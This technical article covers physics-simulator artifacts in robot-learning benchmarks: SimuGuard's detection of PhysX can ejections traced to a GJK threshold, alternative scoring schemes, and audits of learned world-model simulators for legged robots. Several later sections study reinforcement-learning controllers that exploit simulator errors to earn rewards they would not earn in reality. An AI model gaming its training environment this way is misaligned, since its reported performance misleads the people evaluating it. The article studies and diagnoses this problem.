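In one attempt at the Place Can Basket task, LingBot-VA sets a 10-gram can in a basket and lets go. The can's speed then jumps from 0.2 m/s to 22 m/s in one time step, although no part of the robot is touching it. The can flies out of the basket, and the script records a failure.

An energy balance would catch this immediately, because the can has gained 2.4 joules with no physical source. A video would show the can flying but not what launched it, because the jump happens between two camera frames.

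To find such events, SimuGuard wraps the simulator's step function without changing the benchmark's code. Before each time step, it records the joint commands. Afterwards, it records the position and velocity of every body, and the depth and impulse of every contact. This adds 7.5 to 11.6 milliseconds of computing time to each step in SAPIEN. It doesn't seem to affect the physics, since all 59 objects the team compared followed identical paths with the recording on and off.

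### Three filters for suspicious motion

The detector looks for an object that starts moving at a contact, faster than gravity or the robot could move it. An object becomes a candidate if it has touched something in the last 40 milliseconds, moves faster than 0.5 m/s, and has changed its velocity by at least 0.35 m/s in one time step, an acceleration of about nine times gravity. Within 240 milliseconds, the object must also travel at least 4 cm and either fly free for 16 milliseconds or keep colliding violently with its container.

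A gravity filter then removes ordinary falls. It compares the object's peak speed in the next 0.1 seconds with the speed of free fall from the height Δ*z* that the object has dropped, and keeps the event only if

$$\frac{v_{\text{peak}}}{\sqrt{2g\,\Delta z}} > 1.5$$

An object in free fall reaches 1.4 m/s after 10 cm, so an object that drops that far has to exceed 2.1 m/s to stay on the list. A carrier filter removes motion that the robot causes through another body, the carrier, such as the motion of bread in a basket that the robot pushes across the floor. The filter discards an event if the object's peak speed is less than 1.5 times that of the fastest carrier.

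The gravity filter makes the most difference in tasks where robots drop things. In a task that puts bottles into a dustbin, it removed all 20 events that the detector had flagged. Across 60 attempts at six tasks, it raised the number on which the detector agreed with human judges from 39 to 58. But comparing speeds is a crude substitute for comparing energies. An object could leave a contact at 1.4 times the free-fall speed, with almost twice the energy that gravity can account for, and the filter would still remove the flag.

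Five robotics engineers rated 60 clips of the can task without knowing where each clip came from. They judged 37 of the 40 detected events physically implausible, and none of the 20 clips the team had added as difficult negatives. So the detector's precision on this task was 92.5%.

The detector's precision was far lower on RoboLab and RoboDojo, two other benchmarks that run on PhysX. A member of the team watched 400 attempts there and judged that only 26% and 30% of the flags, respectively, were real artifacts. Many of RoboLab's false flags came from a shelf rack sliding on a table. The same reviewer found one artifact among 200 attempts that the detector had not flagged. A much simpler rule, which flags the attempts with the highest speeds, had a precision of 20% on RoboLab at the same flag rate. On a new benchmark, the detector can therefore help select attempts for a person to watch,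 but the number of flags should not be reported as the number of artifacts.

### Replaying an attempt bit for bit

To find out whether an artifact decided the outcome of an attempt, the team has to repeat the attempt with only the artifact changed. Restarting from a state saved just before the artifact works poorly in PhysX, because the engine caches contact information from earlier steps and nobody can restore that cache. The restarted simulation soon strays from the original by millimetres or even centimetres. Test scenes built from saved positions and velocities have the same problem.

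SimuGuard therefore rebuilds the scene from its seed, the number that fixes all the random choices, and applies the recorded commands from the first time step. The team replayed 96 failed RoboTwin attempts, 2.4 million steps in all, and every recorded number matched to the last bit. Another 25 replays on a different computer also matched.

To reproduce recorded runs, SimuGuard had to restore some values that have nothing to do with physics. RoboTwin's scripts check how far the robot was told to open its gripper. When SimuGuard didn't restore this value, its replays reproduced only 7 of 12 failures in a bowl-stacking task. LIBERO, a benchmark that runs on MuJoCo, overwrites the solver's starting guess between steps. All 400 replays matched the recordings when they used the recorded guesses, compared with none of 33 without them.

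A rerun replays a recording with one setting changed. If the change applies from the first step, even the grasp goes differently. Limiting how fast PhysX pushes bodies apart from the start of the rerun turned 19 of 21 failures with an artifact into successes, but it did the same for the only two failures on the can task that had no artifact. The team therefore introduces the change 0.1 seconds before the artifact, so that everything up to that moment is identical to the recording.

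With this method, a separation limit of 1 m/s turned 18 of the 21 failures into successes. Making the can ten times as heavy did so for 14, and adding solver passes did so for 12. These counts are weak evidence on their own, because any disturbance can change where a flying can lands. The can's median peak speed is more informative. It was 1.4 m/s with the limit, 3.7 m/s with the heavier can and 11.2 m/s with more solver passes, so only the limit substantially reduced the throwing.

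### An overlap that did not exist

PhysX had thrown the can to correct a false overlap. The engine treats the can and the basket as sets of convex pieces, and for each nearby pair it searches for the two closest points with an algorithm named GJK, after Gilbert, Johnson and Keerthi. GJK narrows the search down with simple figures such as segments and triangles. A triangle with almost no area would cause numerical trouble, so the code rejects a triangle with corners *a*, *b* and *c* if

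$$|ab \times ac|^2 \le \varepsilon$$

where *ab* and *ac* are two of its edges as vectors, in metres. The left side is four times the square of the triangle's area.

In PhysX 5.3.1, which RoboTwin uses, ε is 2⁻²³, or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. This value rules out every triangle smaller than 1.7 cm², including a right triangle with legs of 1.8 cm. The fault depends on the choice of units. If the same triangle were measured in centimetres, the left side would be 10.5 and it would pass. The basket's thin wall is made of pieces small enough to fail.

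Once the code has rejected a good triangle, the search gets stuck and returns two points that are not the closest. PhysX then computes the contact from the faces those points lie on. If one of them is on the far side of the wall, the distance comes out negative, and the engine reports an overlap equal to the gap plus the thickness of the piece. In the attempt with the 22 m/s can, the two pieces were 21 mm apart, but PhysX reported a 27.5 mm overlap. A real overlap can't grow faster than the bodies move, and the can typically moved less than a millimetre in such a step.

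PhysX 5.4.0 lowers ε to 2⁻⁴⁶, which rejects only triangles smaller than 0.06 mm². When the team fed recorded positions to the contact code outside the simulator, version 5.3.1 reproduced all 20 false contacts they had traced. With the new threshold, only the real contacts remained. But SAPIEN 3.0.0 and 3.0.3 still contain PhysX 5.3.1, so a benchmark can still have a fault that the engine's developers have already fixed.

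### Twenty millimetres in one time step

A false overlap would do less harm if the engine removed it slowly. NVIDIA's *Best Practices Guide* explains that overlapping objects can "explode" because PhysX tries to resolve an overlap in a single time step. It recommends limiting the depenetration velocity, the speed at which the engine may push bodies apart.

The speed is easy to estimate. Across 99 artifacts on the can task, the median reported overlap was 21.5 mm. To remove it in one step, the can has to move at

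$$v = \frac{d}{\Delta t} = \frac{0.0215\ \text{m}}{0.004\ \text{s}} \approx 5.4\ \text{m/s}$$

The team measured a velocity change of 4.36 m/s. According to a reply in *How are penetration forces calculated in PhysX 4 and 5*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, the engine multiplies *d*/Δ*t* by a factor between 0 and 1, which helps to explain the difference. In PhysX 4 the factor was always 0.8, which would give 4.3 m/s. PhysX 5 adapts the factor, so the close match may be a coincidence. Objects can also move faster than the formula predicts. For the can that left at 22 m/s, an overlap of 27.5 mm gives only 6.9 m/s, and the source of the remaining speed is unclear.

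To study the removal separately, the team left out the robot and released the can in the basket at 300 different poses, most of them with a real overlap. In the table, a can counts as thrown if it reached at least 1 m/s and ended up at least 4 cm away. Removal time is the overlap divided by the exit speed.

| Engine and setting | Cans thrown | Exit speed | Removal time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin's settings | 91% | 8.77 m/s | 2.6 ms |
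| PhysX, can ten times as heavy | 90% | 6.86 m/s | 3.3 ms |
| PhysX, more solver passes | 90% | 16.78 m/s | 1.4 ms |
| PhysX, separation limit 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 m/s | 16.5 ms |
| PhysX, separation limit 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 m/s | 169 ms |
| MuJoCo, default | 5% | 0.56 m/s | 38.6 ms |
| MuJoCo, stiffer contact | 42% | 1.99 m/s | 10.6 ms |

MuJoCo's advantage comes mostly from its default setting. When the team cut its contact time constant from 20 to 8 milliseconds, it threw 42% of the cans. Similarly, Bullet pushed a can out of a 20 mm overlap at about 1 m/s by default, but at 10 m/s when the team raised its error correction.

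NVIDIA's guide also suggests that more velocity passes may help, because they remove energy that the separation added. The team raised the velocity passes from 1 to 8, but also raised the position passes from 10 to 32, and the exit speed nearly doubled. In a separate test from a 20 mm overlap, using 32 position passes raised the speed from 4.2 to 11.9 m/s. The position passes therefore probably caused the increase, and the advice on velocity passes remains untested.

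### What the repair changed

Failures containing artifacts were concentrated in five RoboTwin tasks that put an object into a thin-walled container. LingBot-VA failed 44 times on these tasks, and 40 of those failures contained an artifact, compared with 12 of its 146 failures on the other 45 tasks. HyVLA had artifacts in 6 of its 10 failures on the five tasks and in none of its 38 failures on six others.

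RoboTwin's own scripted demonstrations had the same problem, even though the script uses the exact position of every object. On the can task, 16 of the script's 22 failures contained an ejection, and 13 of those 16 passed with the separation limit. RoboTwin tests a controller only on starting positions where the demonstration works, so the artifact also affected which positions were tested.

A run can contain an artifact and still succeed. LingBot-VA had 19 such successes on the five tasks, 16 of them on the can task, where a thrown can sometimes lands back in the basket.

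The strongest evidence comes from changing the single constant in a copy of SAPIEN and running the controllers again. LingBot-VA then succeeded in 98 of 100 new attempts on the five tasks, compared with 89 in the released engine, and its attempts with an artifact fell from 12 to none. Of the 83 starting positions scored in both engines, 8 led to success only with the repair and 2 only without it. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in nine, so LingBot-VA's result alone is not conclusive. HyVLA's result is firmer, with successes rising from 269 to 290 in 300 attempts and attempts with an artifact falling from 40 to 1. On 39 other tasks, LingBot-VA's score barely changed with the repair, going from 721 to 719 out of 780.

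The team also compared how five controllers performed in each engine and on a real robot. The rank correlation with the robot results was 0.40 in the released engine and 0.97 in the repaired one. The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because each controller made only 30 attempts on the robot and the top four scored between 20 and 24, so their true order is uncertain. Two of those four also tied in the repaired engine.

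The new threshold doesn't fix every false contact. In RoboDojo, a test tube shot out of a rack at 4.3 m/s after PhysX paired it with the far side of a thin wall. The symptom is the same, but RoboDojo runs its physics on a GPU, where PhysX uses different contact code that doesn't involve the triangle threshold. For two such events, the CPU version of PhysX detected no overlap.

The threshold also doesn't help when the overlap is real. In a standard test scene, a heavy cube lands on a light one and sinks 32 mm into it. With either threshold, PhysX threw the light cube out at 63 m/s, almost five times the highest speed a fall in the scene could produce.

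### Four scores for the same attempts

If a benchmark's developers can't repair the engine, they have to decide what to do with the flagged attempts. LingBot-VA made 260 attempts on the five tasks and succeeded in 216. Of the 59 attempts with an artifact, 19 succeeded and 40 failed. The score would be 75.8% if all 59 had failed and 98.5% if all 59 had succeeded. The team compares four scores that fall between these limits.

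| Score | Treatment of flagged attempts | LingBot-VA | HyVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | Count them as recorded | 83.1% | 90.0% |
| Replay | Replay them with a brief separation limit | 87.3% | 91.0% |
| Exclusion | Drop them | 98.0% | 95.6% |
| New attempts | Run every task again with the limit always on | 87.1% | 78.4% |

The reported score treats every ejection as the controller's fault. The replay score comes from rerunning the recorded commands with a limit on only the thrown object's separation speed, from 0.1 seconds before the artifact to 0.2 seconds after it. Among the attempts with an artifact, 21 of the 40 failures became successes and 10 of the 19 successes became failures, which gives a replay score of (216 + 21 − 10)/260. As a check, the team applied the same brief limit to 133 attempts without an artifact, and no outcome changed.

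The robot can't react during a replay. If the can stays in the basket, the arm still repeats the motions it made when the can flew away. This may be why so many successes were lost, and it probably makes the replay score too low.

Excluding the flagged attempts leaves 197 successes in 201 attempts. This method assumes that the flagged attempts were no harder than the rest, and it can discard failures that would have happened anyway. It also puts LingBot-VA ahead of HyVLA, which leads in the reported and replay scores.

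The exclusion score was the better guess here, although the team prefers the replay score. In new attempts on the team's repaired engine, LingBot-VA succeeded 98% of the time and HyVLA 97%, much closer to their exclusion scores than to their replay scores. The mix of tasks and starting positions was not quite the same, however, and exclusion might do badly on another benchmark. The team recommends repairing the engine wherever artifacts are frequent, which makes it unnecessary to choose between the two scores.

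### A limit that made other tasks harder

HyVLA's 78.4% is unusual in the table because a remedy for ejections lowered its score by more than ten percentage points. The loss came from two tasks. With the limit always on, HyVLA's successes fell from 19 of 20 to 10 of 22 at putting an object in a basket, and from 20 of 20 to 14 of 20 with bread. LingBot-VA's successes on the object task also fell, from 18 to 10 of 20. Both controllers reached 20 of 20 on the two bowl-stacking tasks.

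The limit itself must have done the harm. Losing any benefit from the ejections can't have been the main cause, because the repaired engine also had almost no ejections, yet LingBot-VA succeeded in all 40 attempts at the object and bread tasks, and HyVLA in 36.

The following explanation of how it did so is a guess. A limit of 1 m/s lets the engine correct at most 4 mm of overlap per time step, but it doesn't remove the false contacts. An object with a false overlap of 20 mm therefore stays "inside" the wall for at least five steps while the engine keeps pushing it. The permanent limit also applied to the robot's fingers, which could sink too far into an object and hold on to it or shift it on release. Unity's *Physics defaultMaxDepenetrationVelocity*, a page about the same setting in a game engine, warns that too low a value can make the separation fail and too high a value can cause instability.

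A change can also raise the score without correcting the physics. Increasing the can's mass from 10 to 100 grams raised LingBot-VA's success rate on the can task from 74% to 96%. But in the test without a robot, PhysX ejected the heavier can just as often as the lighter one.

### Objects inside the floor, objects stuck to the hand

SimuGuard also found two errors that hardly affected the scores. In LIBERO, 650 of 2,000 stored starting scenes place objects inside the floor or the table, as much as 38 mm deep. MuJoCo pushes the objects out at up to 1.8 m/s, and they hop and come to rest before the controller starts to act. The controller π0.5 succeeded in 96.2% of the attempts that started from these scenes and 94.8% of the rest. Sims's creatures had a similar settling period before their trials.

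On RoboLab, objects sometimes stick to a gripper that has already opened. The team flagged an attempt if the object touched only the fingers half a second after release and then moved at least 10 cm with them. This rule flagged 179 of 4,800 attempts. The team checked 20 of those by eye, and in 10 the object was stuck to the gripper or passing through it. Dropping all flagged attempts would raise π0.5's score from 28.1% to 29.2%.

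While controllers were acting, artifacts were rarer and slower on the MuJoCo benchmarks. They appeared in 2 of 400 attempts on LIBERO and 5 of 300 on RoboCasa. MuJoCo can still report false contacts. In one attempt, it reported that a mug was 243 mm deep in part of a microwave, while its own distance measurement gave 1.4 mm.

### What an audit of walking robots would need

The Tsinghua team did not audit any walking robots, so how their method would carry over is an inference.

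The detector would need different filters for locomotion. It detects objects that move without a push from the robot, but in locomotion the object is the robot itself, which pushes itself along all the time. A foot that lands at 1 m/s and stops within one time step exceeds the velocity threshold. The detector would also miss a small, steady error. The 5-newton push that the energy balance missed for a 10 kg robot changes its velocity by only 2 mm/s in a 4-millisecond time step, which is 1/175 of the threshold.

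It would probably be better to check each footfall separately. Between touchdown and lift-off, fixed ground can do no net work on a foot:

$$\sum_{k} f_k \cdot \Delta x_k \;\le\; 0$$

Here *f*ₖ is the force of the ground on the foot during time step *k*, and Δ*x*ₖ is how far the part of the foot touching the ground moves in that step. The sum has to cover the whole footfall, because a springy floor stores energy first and returns it later. On flat ground, the vertical and horizontal parts should each pass separately, so that energy lost in the landing can't offset energy gained from a forward push.

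In PhysX, the auditor could not take *f*ₖ directly from the engine. According to the forum reply, the engine is meant to remove the forces that correct overlaps, which the audit needs, before it reports the contact forces. The auditor would have to compare the robot's motion with the motion those reported forces would produce.

The rule that an overlap can't grow faster than the bodies move would apply without changes. A foot descending at 1 m/s can sink at most 4 mm deeper in a 4-millisecond step, so a 20 mm overlap that appears in one step must be false. This rule would not have caught the wheel edges on Marot's skater, because those edges really did clip the floor.

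The audit would have to record contacts between the robot's own parts, and the reruns would have to vary more than contact settings. In *Physics causing jumps on humanoid robot on flat ground*, a post on NVIDIA's forum, MrOCW describes a simulated G1 humanoid that jumped and slid around as soon as the simulation started. A reply attributed this to very stiff joint motors without damping. MrOCW never confirmed it, but a detector limited to the feet would have flagged the contacts and missed such a cause.

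The scoring methods also fail when a controller has learned to exploit the artifact. The controller may trigger the error at every stride, so dropping the flagged runs could leave no runs to score, or only those in which the exploit didn't work. A limit that lasts 0.3 seconds would barely cover one stride. Replaying recorded commands in corrected physics is also unreliable. Even with the arms, 27 of 197 successful attempts without an artifact failed when replayed in the repaired engine, because the replay drifted away from the recording.

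The team also tried a variant that looks more promising, which replays an attempt up to one second before the artifact and then lets the controller take over with its sensors on. With the can's speed capped, 15 of 21 failures became successes, compared with 10 when the physics was unchanged. Those 10 occurred because the controller's own randomness often led it to act differently. The difference between the two results could be due to chance. For a walking robot, a tester could repeat both versions many times from the same moment and compare the distances covered, using the runs in unchanged physics to avoid attributing chance improvements to the correction.

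Recording a whole training run would be excessive. *legged_robot_config.py*, a settings file for training legged robots, lists defaults of 4,096 robots in parallel and 20-second episodes. At 4 milliseconds per step, one round of episodes is about 20 million robot-steps. Recording each one takes roughly 10 milliseconds in SAPIEN, so the round would take about 57 hours to record. Recording many robots together on a graphics chip should be much faster, but it would still make more sense to save the controller at intervals and audit a few runs of each version.

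A controller that had learned to exploit the fault would need retraining in the repaired engine before its score there meant much. The developer would then have to repeat the audit, since the retrained controller might exploit a different error.

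## When the simulator is itself a neural network

The Tsinghua team traced a flying can to one constant in PhysX and corrected it. Controllers can also exploit errors when they are trained in a learned simulator, which is a neural network trained on recorded motion to predict a robot's next state. Its physics is spread over a million or more learned parameters, so it has no single constant like that to correct.

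Li, Krause and Hutter built such a simulator for the ANYmal D quadruped in *Robotic World Model* (2025). The network takes in the last 32 states and motor commands and predicts the state 20 milliseconds later, along with contacts and falls. Each state is 45 numbers: the body's linear and angular velocity, the direction of gravity, and the angle, speed and torque of 12 joints. The network has no contact model or integrator, and nothing in it enforces conservation of energy. A tester can't halve the time step, because the network has learned only 20-millisecond steps.

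To train a controller, the program starts 4,096 imagined robots from recorded states. At each step, the controller chooses a command and the network predicts the result, which becomes the input for the next step. After 100 steps, or two seconds of imagined motion, PPO adjusts the controller and the cycle repeats. The network first learned from 6 million steps recorded in an ordinary physics simulator, so it could also have learned any artifacts in those recordings.

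### Small errors fed back into the network

Suppose each prediction adds an error ε, and the network multiplies the error already in its input by a factor *a*. After *k* steps, the total is

$$e_k = \varepsilon\,\frac{a^k - 1}{a - 1}$$

If *a* is above 1, old errors grow. If it is below 1, they fade and the total levels off.

In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) rebuilt the ETH group's network and measured this growth. Developers usually train such a network to predict one step ahead, always from a recorded state. Li's team instead trained theirs to predict eight steps in a row, continuing from its own predictions. The table applies the formula to Singh's growth rates for the two methods.

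| | Trained one step ahead | Trained on eight-step runs |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate per second | +0.61 | −0.43 |
| Total error after 100 steps | 195ε | 67ε |
| Total error after 368 steps | 7,200ε | 112ε |

In Singh's measurements, the networks trained to predict one step ahead had 14% less error after one step, but 2.6 times as much after 100 steps and 5.4 times as much after 368. This gap is smaller than in the table, presumably because errors partly cancel and joint angles can't drift without limit. The growth rate is also not a reliable test by itself, since the network that the ETH group released amplifies small errors at 0.70 per second and still predicts well.

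Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, found a similar reversal at longer ranges. A network trained mostly on 8-step runs was more accurate over 32 steps than one trained on 32-step runs, but less accurate over 160 steps. The simulator that scores better on a short accuracy test can therefore be the worse one for training a controller.

### Why training finds the favorable errors

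A network whose errors average out to zero can still mislead training. Suppose 1,000 gaits would each earn 10 points on the real robot, and the network's errors shift each predicted score at random, with a standard deviation of one point. The highest predicted score will typically be about 13 points. Training picks the gait with that score, even though the extra three points come entirely from the network's errors.

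Errors also tend to be largest where the recordings contain few examples, and a controller in training keeps trying movements that nobody recorded. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with TRON 1, a two-legged robot. A network trained on the motion of a single controller predicted that the robot would walk steadily under a different controller, but in a physics simulator the robot collapsed immediately.

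Researchers call a controller's use of such errors model bias. *Benchmarking Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2019) compared 11 methods that learn or use a model of the physics across 18 simulated tasks. On a two-legged walker, a planner scored 7,720 with the true physics and 260 with learned physics, using the same search method. Collecting more data did not close such gaps. The scores don't show how much of the loss came from exploitation, since a planner with an inaccurate model also makes ordinary mistakes.

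Early in training, the predicted reward rose above the reward measured in the physics simulator. Li's team attributes this to the controller exploiting small errors in the network. Their method corrects this by regularly running the controller in the physics simulator and training the network on the results. When an exploit makes the robot fall, the fall becomes a training example. This process took more than 20 failures on average, too many to risk on a real ANYmal, so the team did this part of the training in simulation.

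The controllers then ran on a real ANYmal D and a Unitree G1 humanoid without further training. They followed speed commands and stayed stable after unexpected impacts. The paper lists a "real tracking reward" of 0.90 both for this method and for PPO trained in an ordinary simulator, but says that well-tuned controllers from accurate simulators still perform better. It does not report the number of hardware trials.

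### Disagreement as a warning

If exploration on the robot is too dangerous, the network has to learn from a fixed set of recordings, and no new data corrects the errors that the controller finds. The usual remedy is to train an ensemble of several networks, each with different random starting values or a different sample of the data. Their predictions should agree where recordings are plentiful and differ where there is too little data to constrain them. PETS, the method behind the cartwheeling half-cheetah, also uses an ensemble.

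In a follow-up, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, gave their network five output heads, each of which predicts the next state, and subtracted their disagreement *u* from the reward:

$$\tilde r = r - \lambda\,u$$

The weight λ needs tuning. At 0.5 or below, controllers earned high rewards in the network but fell or collided when tested outside it. At 2 or above, the robot mostly stood still, since the heads agreed on that state. At 1, it walked. The team then trained a controller without a physics simulator, using about an hour of recordings of a real ANYmal D, and it ran on the robot. The evidence for this last step is a video, not measured trials.

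Dai and colleagues used the same kind of penalty to adapt TRON 1 to a slippery floor and to a 15 kg load, about 80% of the robot's weight. They compared several settings in a physics simulator, running 500 trials for each.

| Training in the network | Success with the load | Success on the slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 94.4% | 77.6% |
| Moderate penalty | 97.0% | 93.6% |
| Penalty ten times as strong | 83.4% | 60.4% |
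| Moderate penalty, runs of 1,000 steps instead of 100 | 71.4% | 12.6% |

The last row shows the harm done by compounding errors. Even with the penalty, a controller trained on 20-second runs did most of its learning after the simulation had diverged from the real world.

On the real robot, the adapted controller succeeded in four of five trials with the load and in all five on an oiled plastic sheet, while the original controller failed every time. Five successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45%. The hardware trials did not include a version without the penalty, so the evidence for the penalty comes from simulation. In tests on a simulated ANYmal D, Zymla and colleagues found that a stronger penalty narrowed the gap between the rewards in the network and in the physics simulator.

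### When every prediction is wrong in the same way

An ensemble can only detect errors that differ between its members. The prediction of head *j* is

$$\hat x_j = x + b + d_j$$

where *x* is the true value, *b* the error that all heads share and *dⱼ* the error of that head alone. The disagreement depends only on the *dⱼ*. If five heads predict a forward speed of 1.19 to 1.21 m/s and the robot would really move at 0.80, the penalty is tiny and the error is 0.4 m/s. A controller that gains from *b* pays almost nothing for it.

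Heads can make the same errors because they learned from the same recordings. If nobody recorded a fall, all five may predict that a stumbling robot recovers. Heads can also share most of the network. In the released ANYmal model, 89% of the parameters each head uses are shared by all five.

Singh found that after 100 steps, the released model's disagreement ranked its errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But only 4.6% of the errors were within one standard deviation of the heads' predictions, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated estimate. Reaching 68% would require multiplying the disagreement by 6.6 after one step and by 31 after 100. A larger λ can correct for a constant factor, but not for one that grows during the run. Five separately trained networks were about twice as well calibrated as five heads, but still far too confident.

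Singh also tried a physics-based check, which tests whether the predicted joint angles change at the predicted joint speeds. It helped to rank whole simulators by accuracy, but during a run it was no better than chance at detecting when the prediction had become useless, because the angles and speeds can agree even when the predicted motion is wrong.

### Training controllers in 33 learned simulators

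These prediction tests use recorded commands, so they don't show what happens when a new controller trains in the network. For the second half of the audit, Singh, an independent researcher, trained controllers in 33 versions of the ANYmal simulator and tested them in a separate physics model.

The ETH group had released its code, one trained network and 200 seconds of simulated trotting. Singh compared the released network with compressed copies of it, copies trained a little further on new data, and networks trained from scratch. He measured prediction error as the average difference between the predicted and recorded values of the 45 state numbers, with each difference divided by that number's normal variation, over runs of 1, 8, 100 and 368 steps.

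Singh built the physics model by hand in MuJoCo from the manufacturer's description of the robot, with a fitted motor model and a 20-millisecond delay. The ETH group's finished controller fell in only 1 of 80 trials in this model, so it is good enough for a sound gait to work. But it differs from both the simulator that produced the recordings and a real robot. When Singh replayed recorded commands in it, the motion had drifted far from the recording after two seconds.

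The first outcome he chose was the total reward in the physics model, and it ranked two simulators highly whose controllers never moved. He therefore added a walking score, which gives each time step

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert v - c\rVert^2 + (\omega - c_\omega)^2}{0.25}\right)$$

where *v* and ω are the robot's speed and turning rate, and *c* and *c*_ω the commanded ones. Steps after a fall count as zero. Standing still scores 0.069 on average and the ETH group's controller 0.942. In the main study, a controller failed if it scored below 0.15, and a simulator failed if most of its controllers did.

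| Simulator | Number | Controllers in the physics model |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | 1 | Walked, with scores of 0.61 and 0.57 |
| Compressed copies | 8 | Walked for the two lightest compressions only |
| Copies trained further on MuJoCo data | 18 | Passed for 5, failed for 13 |
| Trained from scratch on the released recording | 4 | Fell or stood still |
| Trained from scratch on MuJoCo data | 2 | Did not walk |

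Even the two controllers from the released model fell in about a third of their trials, because the laptop allowed only 500 training updates.

Singh trained 18 copies of the released model further on motion from his MuJoCo robot, which should have made them better simulators of that robot. All 18 predicted the robot's motion more accurately one and eight steps ahead, but 20 small training steps were enough to stop the model from producing walking controllers. At a tenth of the learning rate, it took between 80 and 160 training steps.

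Simulators that were more accurate over short ranges therefore tended to produce worse walking. Across the 18 copies and the original, the correlation between 8-step accuracy and walking was about −0.4. The three simulators with the lowest 1-step error were all failures, as were the three with the lowest 8-step error. Accuracy over 100 steps was a better guide, but its correlation with walking was only 0.16, with a 95% interval from −0.34 to 0.65.

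Singh registered his main questions before the results existed. He asked whether 100-step error predicts walking, and whether two other measures (the growth rate and the joint consistency check) predict it better than short-range error does. He could not answer any of these questions because, with 19 closely related simulators, the intervals were too wide.

A secondary test gave a clearer result. Singh ran the ETH group's finished controller inside each simulator and recorded how well it followed commands and how much the five heads disagreed. These measures correlated at about 0.8 with how well newly trained controllers walked. The test takes little compute, but it requires a controller that already works. Since all 19 simulators come from the same released model, the test may also measure only how much each one differs from that model.

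### Exploitation or poor training

The failures don't all have the same cause. There is good evidence that controllers exploited three of the simulators trained from scratch on the released recording. Inside these simulators, the controllers earned imagined rewards of 3.8 to 5.1, compared with 2.1 for the controller from the released model, and at most 0.2% of imagined runs ended in a fall. In the physics model, the same controllers fell in all 80 trials. Their imagined motion was also 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recordings as that of the ETH group's controller.

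The rewards alone are weak evidence, because these three networks had a single head and therefore no disagreement penalty. The falls are better evidence, because when Singh gave the networks the true motion leading up to a fall, they predicted the fall in at most 12% of cases. The networks had learned from a recording with no falls, and the controllers moved into states where a real robot would fall but the imagined one kept going. Singh calls this "model exploitation in a concrete form", and it fits the definition of a simulator exploit.

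The networks trained on MuJoCo data failed for a different reason. In the one trained on 6 million steps, imagined runs shrank from 228 steps to a single step during training. The heads disagreed so much that the penalty at every step exceeded any reward for walking, so the controller learned to end the run at once. As with the bicycle that rode in circles, the fault was in the reward rather than the physics, because a real robot can also end a run by falling. Poor training mostly explains these failures. Singh found that he had scaled the state numbers badly and had trained the networks on a number of examples equal to only a tenth to a fifth of the dataset.

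It is not known why the 13 copies failed. Most of their controllers fell often, as controllers that exploit simulator errors would. But two rarely fell and scored little better than standing still, and training broke down completely for two others. A direct test would be to run each failed controller in the simulator it was trained in. If it walks there but falls in MuJoCo, it depends on something in its own simulator that MuJoCo lacks, possibly an error. If it falls in both, it never learned to walk.

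Developers may be able to avoid such failures by recording many controllers and adjusting one that can already walk instead of training a new one. Dai and colleagues did both when they trained a network further on new data, and their controllers improved. Their half hour of recordings came from 20 controllers, including immature ones. A controller that can already walk also stays close to motions that the network has seen. In a separate test with the number of recorded steps fixed at 40,000, controllers scored 0.15 when all the steps came from one controller and 0.90 when they came from 320.
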